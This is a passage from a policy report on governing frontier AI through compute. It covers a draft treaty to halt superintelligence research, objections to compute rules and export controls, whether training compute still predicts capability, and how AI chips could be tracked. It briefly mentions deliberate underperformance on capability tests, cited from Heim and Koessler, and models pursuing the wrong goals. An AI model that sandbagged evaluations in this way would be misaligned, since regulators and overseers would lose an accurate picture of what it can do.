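The draft estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, which is a more manageable number. Inspectors could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in the organisations most likely to break the rules. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its former level, but he calls the figure speculative.

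He lists 28 possible measures, from lie detectors to sting operations. One of the most useful relies on the fact that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale. A secret group would eventually want a big cluster to test its ideas or train a model with them, and the big clusters would be monitored. Inspectors or their software could compare the training code there with known methods. An unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. This check would not work if the group also had a large secret data centre.

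AI systems that can do research would make such treaties harder to verify. A group with such a model would need chips but few human experts, so there would be fewer people who could be interviewed or might report a violation. Scher suggests making new models bad at research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. That would not affect capable models that already exist.

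### What the drafters concede

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that its proposal has drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Governments could also abuse their new powers over chips and researchers.

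The draft would reduce some of these drawbacks. Existing models would keep running. Inspectors would read sensitive data on site and could not take copies away. Owners would keep their chips, and governments could offer to buy them or subsidise the electricity. The drafters offer no comparable remedy for the loss of the American lead. They accept that a Chinese company would soon catch up if the United States paused alone, but they think racing to stay ahead is more dangerous.

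The drafters respond to concerns about authoritarian control by arguing that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This argument depends on someone being able to make such a system obey, which the drafters consider unlikely, so it will mainly persuade readers who are more optimistic about safety than they are. Scher also warns that governments could monitor researchers as a means of political repression.

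Whether such a treaty is worthwhile depends on how likely catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% may find all these drawbacks bearable, while someone who puts it at one in ten thousand will probably see a treaty that stops most progress in general-purpose AI and permits air strikes as the larger danger.

Others may find the draft too lenient because it leaves the chips in place. A government that openly broke the treaty and took over a site like New Carlisle could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four days, less than the five days the draft gives a country accused of a violation to explain itself. If members destroyed the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The drafters considered this but judged that the benefits of existing AI were worth the risk, provided monitoring was strong and members were willing to use force.

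## The case against governing AI through compute

The MIRI drafters admit that their treaty would have serious drawbacks but think it is worth adopting anyway. Opponents disagree, and many of their objections also apply to licences and export controls. Some expect such rules to slow useful innovation or make the United States lose its lead. Others worry about the effects on competition between AI companies or on countries that make no chips. Some critics take the dangers of AI seriously but would regulate something other than compute.

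### Innovation and the American lead

The US administration objects to the whole project. Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House science office, argued in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that a focus on speculative risks "inhibits a competitive ecosystem, entrenches incumbents, and isolates developing countries". He compared AI with nuclear power, which he thinks the world abandoned for decades. He wants each country to adapt its existing rules for particular uses and sectors. A health regulator might then check AI used in medicine, but nobody would regulate training itself. Abel Torres of the US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the speech, partly because its focus on deployment benefits the American firms that dominate applied AI.

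This objection is stronger against a cap on training than against a duty to report training runs, because reporting doesn't stop anyone from training. Supporters of an international cap often reply that it would bind China too. If someone can check that China complies, that answers the fear of falling behind, but not the fear of losing the lead. If American developers were six months ahead when both countries agreed to stop at the same level, Chinese developers could keep training until they reached it, and the American lead would be gone after about six months.

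The Institute for Progress thinks governments could limit the riskiest automated research without slowing innovation overall. It also warns that governments without a plan may respond to a crisis with cruder measures, such as the ban on AI data centres that some politicians have proposed. Both claims are forecasts, like the administration's.

The administration itself intervenes when it sees a security threat. In June 2026 it used export-control law to keep two Anthropic models off the market because there was no AI-specific safety law to use, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Yet Kratsios had told Congress in January that innovators need "regulatory clarity and certainty", Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reports. A published threshold would give companies more certainty than such orders.

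### What compliance costs

At the same hearing, Kratsios said that start-ups should not have to comply with many different states' rules. But the frontier AI laws barely affect start-ups. Going by published compute estimates, only OpenAI and xAI exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds in California's SB 53. When BIS proposed quarterly reports on large training runs in 2024, it expected the rule to cover at most about 15 companies. It estimated that reporting would take them roughly 5,000 hours a year in total, about the work of two or three full-time employees. BIS had a reason to keep its estimate low, and nobody could test it because the rule never took effect.

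Some estimates of the EU AI Act's cost are much larger. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, predicted that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. It took its unit costs from a study for the European Commission, and researchers behind that study replied that the think tank had misapplied them. Both sets of figures concern "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and don't cover the duties that start at 10^25 FLOP, which the EU added to the Act later.

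Those duties could matter most to developers near the lower European threshold, because any fixed compliance cost is a larger share of a smaller training budget. For a rough calculation, assume that a developer needs 20 people to comply, at $300,000 each per year, and can rent an H100 for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days and costs about $140 million, so the $6 million for compliance staff adds about 4%. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs a tenth as much, so the same staff would add more than 40%.

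Under a licensing system, delays could cost a developer more than the paperwork. If those 29,000 chips stood idle while a regulator considered an application, the developer would lose $1.4 million a day. This is a worst case, because the developer would probably find other work for the chips.

Supporters therefore have good grounds to say that thresholds of 10^25 FLOP and above exempt nearly all developers. But the MIRI draft would require approval starting at 10^22 FLOP, which would affect university laboratories.

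### What export controls cost American chipmakers

The evidence on export controls is better because chipmakers publish their financial results. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. That quarter, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of chips (NVIDIA, 2025). It forecast about $8 billion of lost sales in the following quarter.

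These are large sums, but Nvidia kept growing. It spent 47% more on research and development in the quarter of the write-off than a year earlier. Its revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, double the figure a year earlier, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Nvidia assumed no sales of data-centre computing to China in its forecast for the next quarter. Jensen Huang says the controls made Nvidia give up a Chinese market worth $50 billion. If that is a yearly figure, it is about a ninth of Nvidia's annual revenue at its current rate.

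Chipmakers also argue that lost sales leave them less money for innovation. A 2024 CSIS analysis of thirty firms, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), found no such harm. But the AI boom may have hidden some of the cost, since Nvidia had plenty of other buyers, and losing the Chinese market would hurt more in a slump.

The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contains three measures to tighten export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia and AMD have asked the administration to get the chip-sale provisions removed or changed, according to a Politico report relayed by Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD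 Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. The companies say overly broad limits would encourage China to develop its own chips faster.

The industry won a similar fight in 2025 over the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer chips to American customers before exporting them. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* objected that the bill covered even older chips that posed no security threat. ITI (2025), a technology trade association, warned that it would strain BIS's limited resources and complicate licensing. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence bill. ITI has an interest in fewer licences, but its point about BIS is plausible, given that G42 and Humain waited six months for their approvals.

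### What they did to China's chips and models

The controls seem to have helped Chinese chipmakers. The market research firm IDC counted shipments of data-centre AI chips in China, and The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) gives the totals for the first half of 2026, along with growth rates. The approximate 2025 figures below are calculated from those rates.

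| Supplier | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 1,210,000 | 678,000 |
| Huawei | just over 300,000 | 572,000 |
| All others | about 390,000 | 758,000 |
| Total | about 1,900,000 | 2,008,000 |

Nvidia shipped over half a million fewer chips, and its competitors more than made up the difference. American policy was only one cause. Beijing requires companies to get approval to import Nvidia chips, and in November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for that approval, according to a Reuters report cited in Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). That is nearly as many as Nvidia shipped to China in the half-year. Beijing might have been less keen on domestic chips if Washington had not cut off American ones, but no one can measure that.

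Counting chips also overstates China's position, because most of the replacement chips are weaker. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the AI computing power that Nvidia does. The Los Angeles Times article *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) quotes an analyst who says Chinese demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. The controls could therefore have both given Huawei more customers and left Chinese developers short of computing power. Opponents of the controls tend to cite Huawei's sales, while supporters tend to cite the shortage.

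Forecasts about this market should be treated with caution, even when they come from outside the industry. The brokerage Bernstein predicted that Nvidia's share in China would fall to around 8% in 2026. IDC put it at 34% for the first half, though the two firms may measure the market differently.

Chinese developers have adapted to the shortage. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted "forks" on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, around major American policy announcements. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes in order to work on it. Forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, against 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The gap is roughly one extra copy of each project every eight weeks, and it was widest around export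 controls. After 2022, Chinese researchers also put relatively more effort into methods that save compute, such as compressing models.

Jin and colleagues present this as an association, not as an effect of the controls. The Chinese government had been encouraging open-source work since at least 2015, and DeepSeek's success could have drawn in programmers even without the controls. Still, the association is awkward for anyone who wants to govern AI by restricting chips, because every method that saves compute lets a given number of chips do more, and Chinese developers publish many of their methods.

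Some critics also cite history as a reason to expect the controls to fail. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a review that found no "substantial evidence" that Cold War export controls had much effect on Soviet technology. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) concludes that any performance gap the controls create is unlikely to last long, citing Chinese memory makers that are catching up with their American and Korean rivals. The gap in total computing power has lasted so far.

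Supporters of the controls see China's progress as a reason to tighten them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group in Washington, attributes that progress to smuggling, remote access and the copying of American models as well as to China's own chips, and wants Congress to close the gaps. If it is right, China's progress under controls with these gaps is little evidence of how well tighter controls would work.

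### Competition and the concentration of power

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. David Sacks, previously Trump's adviser on AI, replied that this looked like "regulatory capture", in which established companies use rules to hold back newer rivals. He wrote that any company frightened by its own models could slow down without permission. He added that the companies also had a selfish motive to slow down, since they could be liable for huge damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

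The charge has some merit. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed Amodei, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement, so support came from companies already at or near the frontier. If governments banned training runs larger than today's largest, those companies could keep selling their existing models, and a newcomer could not build a better one by outspending them.

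The existing laws, however, put duties on the largest developers, leave small ones alone, and let anyone enter the market without permission. The price of chips is a much higher barrier than the reporting. The start-up in the example above would need about $140 million before it had any duties under California's law. Small developers can also do a lot without large training runs. Jin and colleagues found that versions of open models fine-tuned by outside developers repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, with the largest gains among small models.

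A licence would be a greater threat to competition because an official could refuse it, perhaps for political reasons. There is no direct evidence on how often that would happen, since no jurisdiction described so far licenses training. Governments might also come to depend on market concentration, because monitoring is easier when a handful of firms make the chips and a handful train the models. That gives regulators a reason to be wary of new entrants. If most of the economy ran on a few licensed models, a flaw in one could cause problems across the economy at once.

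Leaving AI companies alone could also concentrate power. The Institute for Progress describes a company that automates its own research and keeps the resulting models for internal use. As the gap between those models and public ones grew, the company could gain great advantages in business, cyber operations or persuasion. The institute calls this risk speculative. It recommends measures that neither penalise cautious companies nor create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, though it is hard to predict which apparatus that would be.

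### Countries without chips

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the New Delhi summit that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Rules enforced through chips are open to this complaint because they give the most influence to the countries that design and make the chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule offended US partners largely by ranking them, even though its quotas were generous in practice. It put India in the middle group of countries, which faced a quota on chips, and Kratsios reminded his Indian audience of this "second tier" a year later. The rule also split the European Union by letting 10 member states buy chips almost freely while limiting the other 17, including Poland and Portugal. The European Commission protested on the day the rule came out, saying that the EU was an economic opportunity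 for the United States and not a security risk.

The treaty proposals would also give some countries more rights than others. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the decision-making council, and countries that stayed out could not normally buy AI chips. Belfield models his chip agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and requires all other members to go without them. India has refused to sign that treaty for more than half a century because it considers this division discriminatory, and it might well refuse a chip agreement on the same model.

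Most of these countries would be accepting rules that others had written, in exchange for chips they could otherwise simply buy. Supporters can reply that Belfield's international agency would help members share in the benefits of AI, and that any country that met the common standards could buy chips. Published conditions are also easier to accept than private bargains.

Kratsios instead offers them loans and technical help from Washington if they reject global governance and build "sovereign" AI on American technology. They would still be subject to American decisions. Nine months after his speech, BIS imposed its new licence requirement on Brazil and four South-East Asian countries. A country without chips depends on the governments that control them with or without an international agreement, but an agreement could at least give it a say in their decisions.

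### Regulating something other than compute

Some critics accept that frontier AI needs oversight but think training runs are the wrong target. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the company instead of the model. A law might apply to any developer that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would cover everything the company does, including experiments and internal use, and the developer could not avoid it by splitting a large run into smaller ones.

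American legislators have partly taken up this idea. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act combine a compute threshold with tests of revenue or spending. But a purely company-based rule would miss a small firm that built a dangerous model cheaply. It would also be hard to use between rival countries. American inspectors might be able to count the chips in a Chinese data centre, but would have much more trouble checking a Chinese company's research budget.

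Testing what a model can do is more direct than either approach, and governments already do some of it. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI, the US testing body, to have at least $84 million a year. But tests also have gaps. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how it performs on open-ended ones. A regulator that relied on tasks with checkable answers could misjudge how close a model was to automating AI research. Most tests also happen after training, a delay that compute rules are meant to avoid.

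Kapoor and colleagues object more broadly that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share the assumption of many AI chief executives that better models will transform society almost on their own, and so concentrate on slowing those models down. Kapoor and colleagues think the speed at which people and organisations change will matter more. For example, they say AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so society has to reform the trials to get the benefit.

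They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think it unwise to rely on keeping these models from dangerous users. They want to make "resilience", society's ability to withstand harm and recover, central, and call it the most neglected defence. This could mean fixing software flaws before attackers find them or detecting outbreaks earlier. These measures would help no matter who trained the model or where, and they need no agreement with China. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience, according to ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*. That is about 300 times the yearly budget proposed for CAISI.

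So far, resilience has been harder to define and measure than a limit on FLOP. ITPro asked more than 50 experts what the term meant, and they could not agree. An auditor can check whether a company reported a training run, but no comparable test shows whether a country is resilient enough. Countries may also build resilience too slowly. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks. In biology, an attacker could use a new capability before anyone had developed a defence. Resilience would also not help against an AI system that did damage people could not recover from.

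Most of these critics could accept some compute rules. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, and the Institute for Progress recommends spending on cyber and biological defences alongside equipment for monitoring chips. The main disagreement is over how much to rely on limits, which depends largely on whether the most dangerous models will keep needing large amounts of compute.

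## Does training compute still track what models can do?

Compute thresholds make sense only if the models trained with the most compute are also the most likely to be dangerous. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe this link as a chain of three correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the real text. A lower loss usually comes with more capabilities, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong goals. None of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

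Researchers best understand the first correlation, between compute and loss. They trained models of many sizes and found "scaling laws", formulas for how loss falls as compute rises. Hooker (2024) explains in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that a small model already learns the common patterns in its training data, and a much larger one mostly adds knowledge of rare cases. The later correlations are less regular. Heim and Koessler mention tasks on which larger models did worse, and abilities that seem to appear suddenly.

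Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a newsletter article from the time of GPT-4, observed that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That link has since weakened. Better methods let newer models do more with the same compute, and developers now get a growing share of capability in ways that a model's total training compute captures poorly.

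### How a threshold ages

If better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by a factor a each year, a capability that first took T FLOP takes T / a^t after t years. With a = 3, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP when Biden's order set that threshold in October 2023 would need 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later. That is little more than DeepSeek-V3 took. A Chinese company renting just under the American remote-access limit could complete that much computation in less than five months.

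Estimates of *a*, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls each year, differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which that compute halved every 8.4 months, making *a* about 2.7 (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range, two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one capability scale, has a central estimate of six, or nine for frontier models alone. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least compute, and estimates *a* at 60.

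The broadest survey is Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Anson Ho wrote in February 2026. He found estimates from 1.1 to 300. His best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Later papers have not narrowed the range. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a figure of about six, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses about three, a rate derived from the falling price of running open models.

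| Yearly factor a | Compute needed after three years for what once took 10^26 FLOP | H100s for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |
| 10 | 10^23 | 29 |
| 50 | 8 × 10^20 | less than one |

The uncertainty is so large partly because developers often keep their training compute secret, and because models reach top scores on most tests before anyone can measure a long trend. The estimates also depend on statistical assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic argued that without this assumption progress could be up to nine times slower. A simpler comparison supports a figure in the low single digits. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as the much older GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. From the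 trend among OpenAI's models on that test, Ho estimates a factor of two to five a year.

The factor may also depend on how much compute the developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design that language models used before it. In small experiments, the modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The paper extrapolates this to a saving of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP. If efficiency gains grow with scale like this, someone with a small cluster benefits much less than the average suggests, and the bottom rows of the table are too alarming. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the result is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Ho also thinks that much of the progress comes from better training data, which the experiments did not test.

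### What the training total misses

GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Much of this post-training is reinforcement learning, which developers use to make "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch found that on some tests these models were as big an improvement as the transformer had been. Epoch still expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

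xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some observers suspect that xAI's methods were behind those of its rivals.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the large initial run, because fine-tuning then usually took about 1% as much compute and re-measuring every modified version would have been a burden. That advice is much weaker now that developers put so much effort into post-training. California and the EU count both pre-training and post-training, which looks safer, though even a complete total can fall while capability rises, as happened with GPT-5.

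The training total excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions. DeepSeek-V3 performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, or 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP. A user could have it attempt a hard problem a thousand times and keep the best answer. That would take one H100 about half an hour at 40% of peak, and the model's training total would still be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

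Toby Ord warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that using more computation to run a model below a threshold could make it as powerful as models above it. He doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation, but he sees no easy way to amend the thresholds to count this computation, because the total would then depend on how each customer used the model. By Epoch AI's count in November 2026, the capacity to run AI agents had risen 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity overall.

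Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that developers can use this method to stay below a compute threshold. Because the student needs a teacher, a regulator who knew about the teacher would at least know that the capability existed, though not who had copied it.

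Training compute can also overstate what a model can do. Developers often train a small model far longer than is efficient because it will be cheap to run. By one estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, making a model ten times cheaper to run takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. A compute threshold could therefore catch a modest model whose developer had optimised it for low running costs.

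### Counting the models above the thresholds

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries. Epoch had enough information for a high-precision estimate of training compute for only nine of them, and gives no figure for eight. It could not rule out that another 22 models also exceeded 10^25 FLOP. It lists Grok-3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4 as above 10^26 FLOP.

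Two forecasts suggest that the number of models above compute thresholds will rise quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assume that the compute used for AI grows about fourfold a year and that 30–40% of it goes into training models for release. They then divide that amount among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then estimates how many other models will come close to that size.

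| Forecast | Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | Not given | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch AI | Start of 2030 | Not given | 235 (61 to 528) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch's run from a conservative scenario to an aggressive one. So far, far fewer models are known than even the conservative scenario forecast. CSIS found only three above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch's data for May 2026. The forecasts may have been too high, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. But it also found that developers increasingly withhold the parameter counts and data sizes needed to estimate compute, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shortfall is due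 to secrecy.

Developers have the capacity for more large runs. Lee (2025) calculated that a single site could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs in a month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Each run would use about twice the EU's compute threshold.

A threshold that moved with the frontier would keep the number of models it covers manageable. Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 new models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. But models would fall below the threshold as the frontier advanced, without becoming any less dangerous. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, even a record-breaking model would fall below it after about 17 months.

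### A verdict or a first filter

Hooker concluded in 2024 that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and that governments had never justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP count doesn't show whether a model has had safety training. One biology model had exceeded the threshold for such models in Biden's order sixfold without clearly posing a new kind of risk. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

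Hooker also pointed to how quickly small models were improving. On one public leaderboard, the best score for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because training compute also depends on the amount of training text, and a small model can train on far more of it. At the time, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, which makes small models, including Aya. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* turned her essay into advice for policymakers.

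Heim and Koessler accept many of these points but think Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for. They want it to be a first filter. Models above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, such as tests and a risk assessment, and the results would largely determine which safety measures the developer had to take. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their risks. Regulators can use the number of users to decide which platforms to examine first, even though it doesn't prove that a platform is harmful.

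Heim and Koessler also argue that capability tests could not replace the compute filter, because the tests come too late and a company could make its model underperform on purpose. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts itself each year, based on an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Any performance measures in that index would have the same problems as capability tests. Her critique is therefore strongest against rules that treat compute as proof of danger, but most of the laws in force use it as a filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend.

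A compute threshold still fails as a filter if dangerous models fall below it. Heim and Koessler expected that post-training would not let models "leapfrog" others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. GPT-5 is some evidence against this, though the public estimates do not show that GPT-4.5 was pre-trained with that much more compute. They also suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for future post-training methods. With a = 10, better methods would use up that margin in a year.

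#### The EU's unfinished revision

It is also not obvious whether regulators should raise or lower a compute threshold. Lowering it as methods improve would burden more start-ups and universities. If regulators learn that models of a certain size are harmless, they should raise the threshold.

In Europe, most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising it, along with giving developers a way to contest their classification. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that made reviewing the threshold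 a priority for the year but gave less priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk.

The AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026 left the duties on general-purpose models in place, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains, and the threshold remains 10^25 FLOP. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models to supervise, but the Commission would then depend more on the neglected criteria to identify capable models below it.

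### Which proposals depend most on the link

Heim and Koessler suggest that cruder measures should carry lighter duties. By that standard, a fixed cap is the hardest rule to defend, because it forbids training runs based on compute alone and fails if even one dangerous model fits under it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year, a capability that takes T FLOP today will fit under a cap of C after log(T/C) / log(a) years. For Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP and MIRI's cap of 10^24, that is 5.7 years if a is 3, and 2.7 years if a is 10. Caps of 10^27 FLOP already allow a model trained with that much compute.

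A cap on training compute might itself slow the algorithmic progress that weakens the link between compute and capability. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that much of what looks like algorithmic progress came from using more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP but multiplies it a thousandfold at 10^25. Researchers limited to small runs might never find out how good such a method was. If such methods are typical, algorithmic progress would slow once a treaty stopped training runs from growing, though nobody has tested this at anything like frontier scale.

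Early-warning schemes can work with a weaker link between compute and capability. They only need to catch most of the leading models, and officials can reset the threshold every year or designate a model that falls below it. It also helps that the companies with the most compute can use better methods too. But these schemes can give false reassurance. Suppose the United States and China declared all training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a Chinese laboratory made a large advance through reinforcement learning on an existing model without reaching that total. American officials would receive no declaration and might conclude that nothing had happened.

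Export controls rely least on the size of any single training run, because experiments, reinforcement learning and heavy use of finished models all need chips. But progress in hardware and software can still weaken them, and Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that it would erode many forms of compute governance over time. Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use also make a developer's largest training run less informative to a monitor than it used to be, and its total stock of chips relatively more informative.

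## Can AI chips be found and followed?

If a developer's stock of chips is becoming a better guide to what it can do than its largest training run, monitors need to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any set of chips big enough to break an agreement must be under supervision. Inspectors therefore have to get every new chip into a monitored data centre, find the chips already elsewhere, and make sure that nobody misuses the monitored ones. They cannot check for misuse at a data centre they don't know about, so tracking and finding the chips come first.

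### Following new chips from the factory

Few plants can make or package advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start counting there. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors follow each chip through testing and packaging until it is installed in a monitored data centre. Suppose a packaging plant finishes 100,000 chips in a month. The testing firm, the server maker and the data centre would each report how many they received. If the data centre installed only 98,000, inspectors would know from these reports at which step to look for the other 2,000.

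Governments would normally refuse any transfer to an unmonitored site and, as in the MIRI draft, halt production they could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough to control new chips with today's supply chain, because governments could stop all production as a last resort. But they considered only technical feasibility, not commercial and legal obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Although TSMC dominates production elsewhere, China would presumably still have to let foreign inspectors into the factories that make Huawei's chips.

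Tracking should keep working even if dangerous models come to need much less compute, because inspectors follow every chip individually. Secret chip factories are a more distant worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build one for frontier chips today, and that if much simpler chips were ever enough to train dangerous models, the factory would still be easier to find than the data centre using them.

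One argument for tracking chips early is that growth in computing capacity would quickly shrink the untracked share. Suppose a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity were untracked today and governments tracked every new chip from now on. If capacity kept growing at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, the untracked share would fall to about 8% in a year and 3% in two years. But the number of untracked chips would stay the same, and enforcing a low cap on training would still require finding them.

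### Finding the chips already in use

Epoch AI's data, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, cover 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate the data centres that house about 15% of them, or three million chips. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government making a serious effort should find more.

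A chip's owner is easier to establish than its location. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the chips, 78%, to the company that owns them, though that does not always show which building they are in. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming a company. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A single site with a million H100s would draw around 1.4 gigawatts and be very hard to hide, so smaller sites are the more realistic concern.

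#### Satellites and electricity meters

Cooling equipment is the best sign of a large data centre in a satellite image. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet the chips fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. A row of towers beside such a small building stands out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

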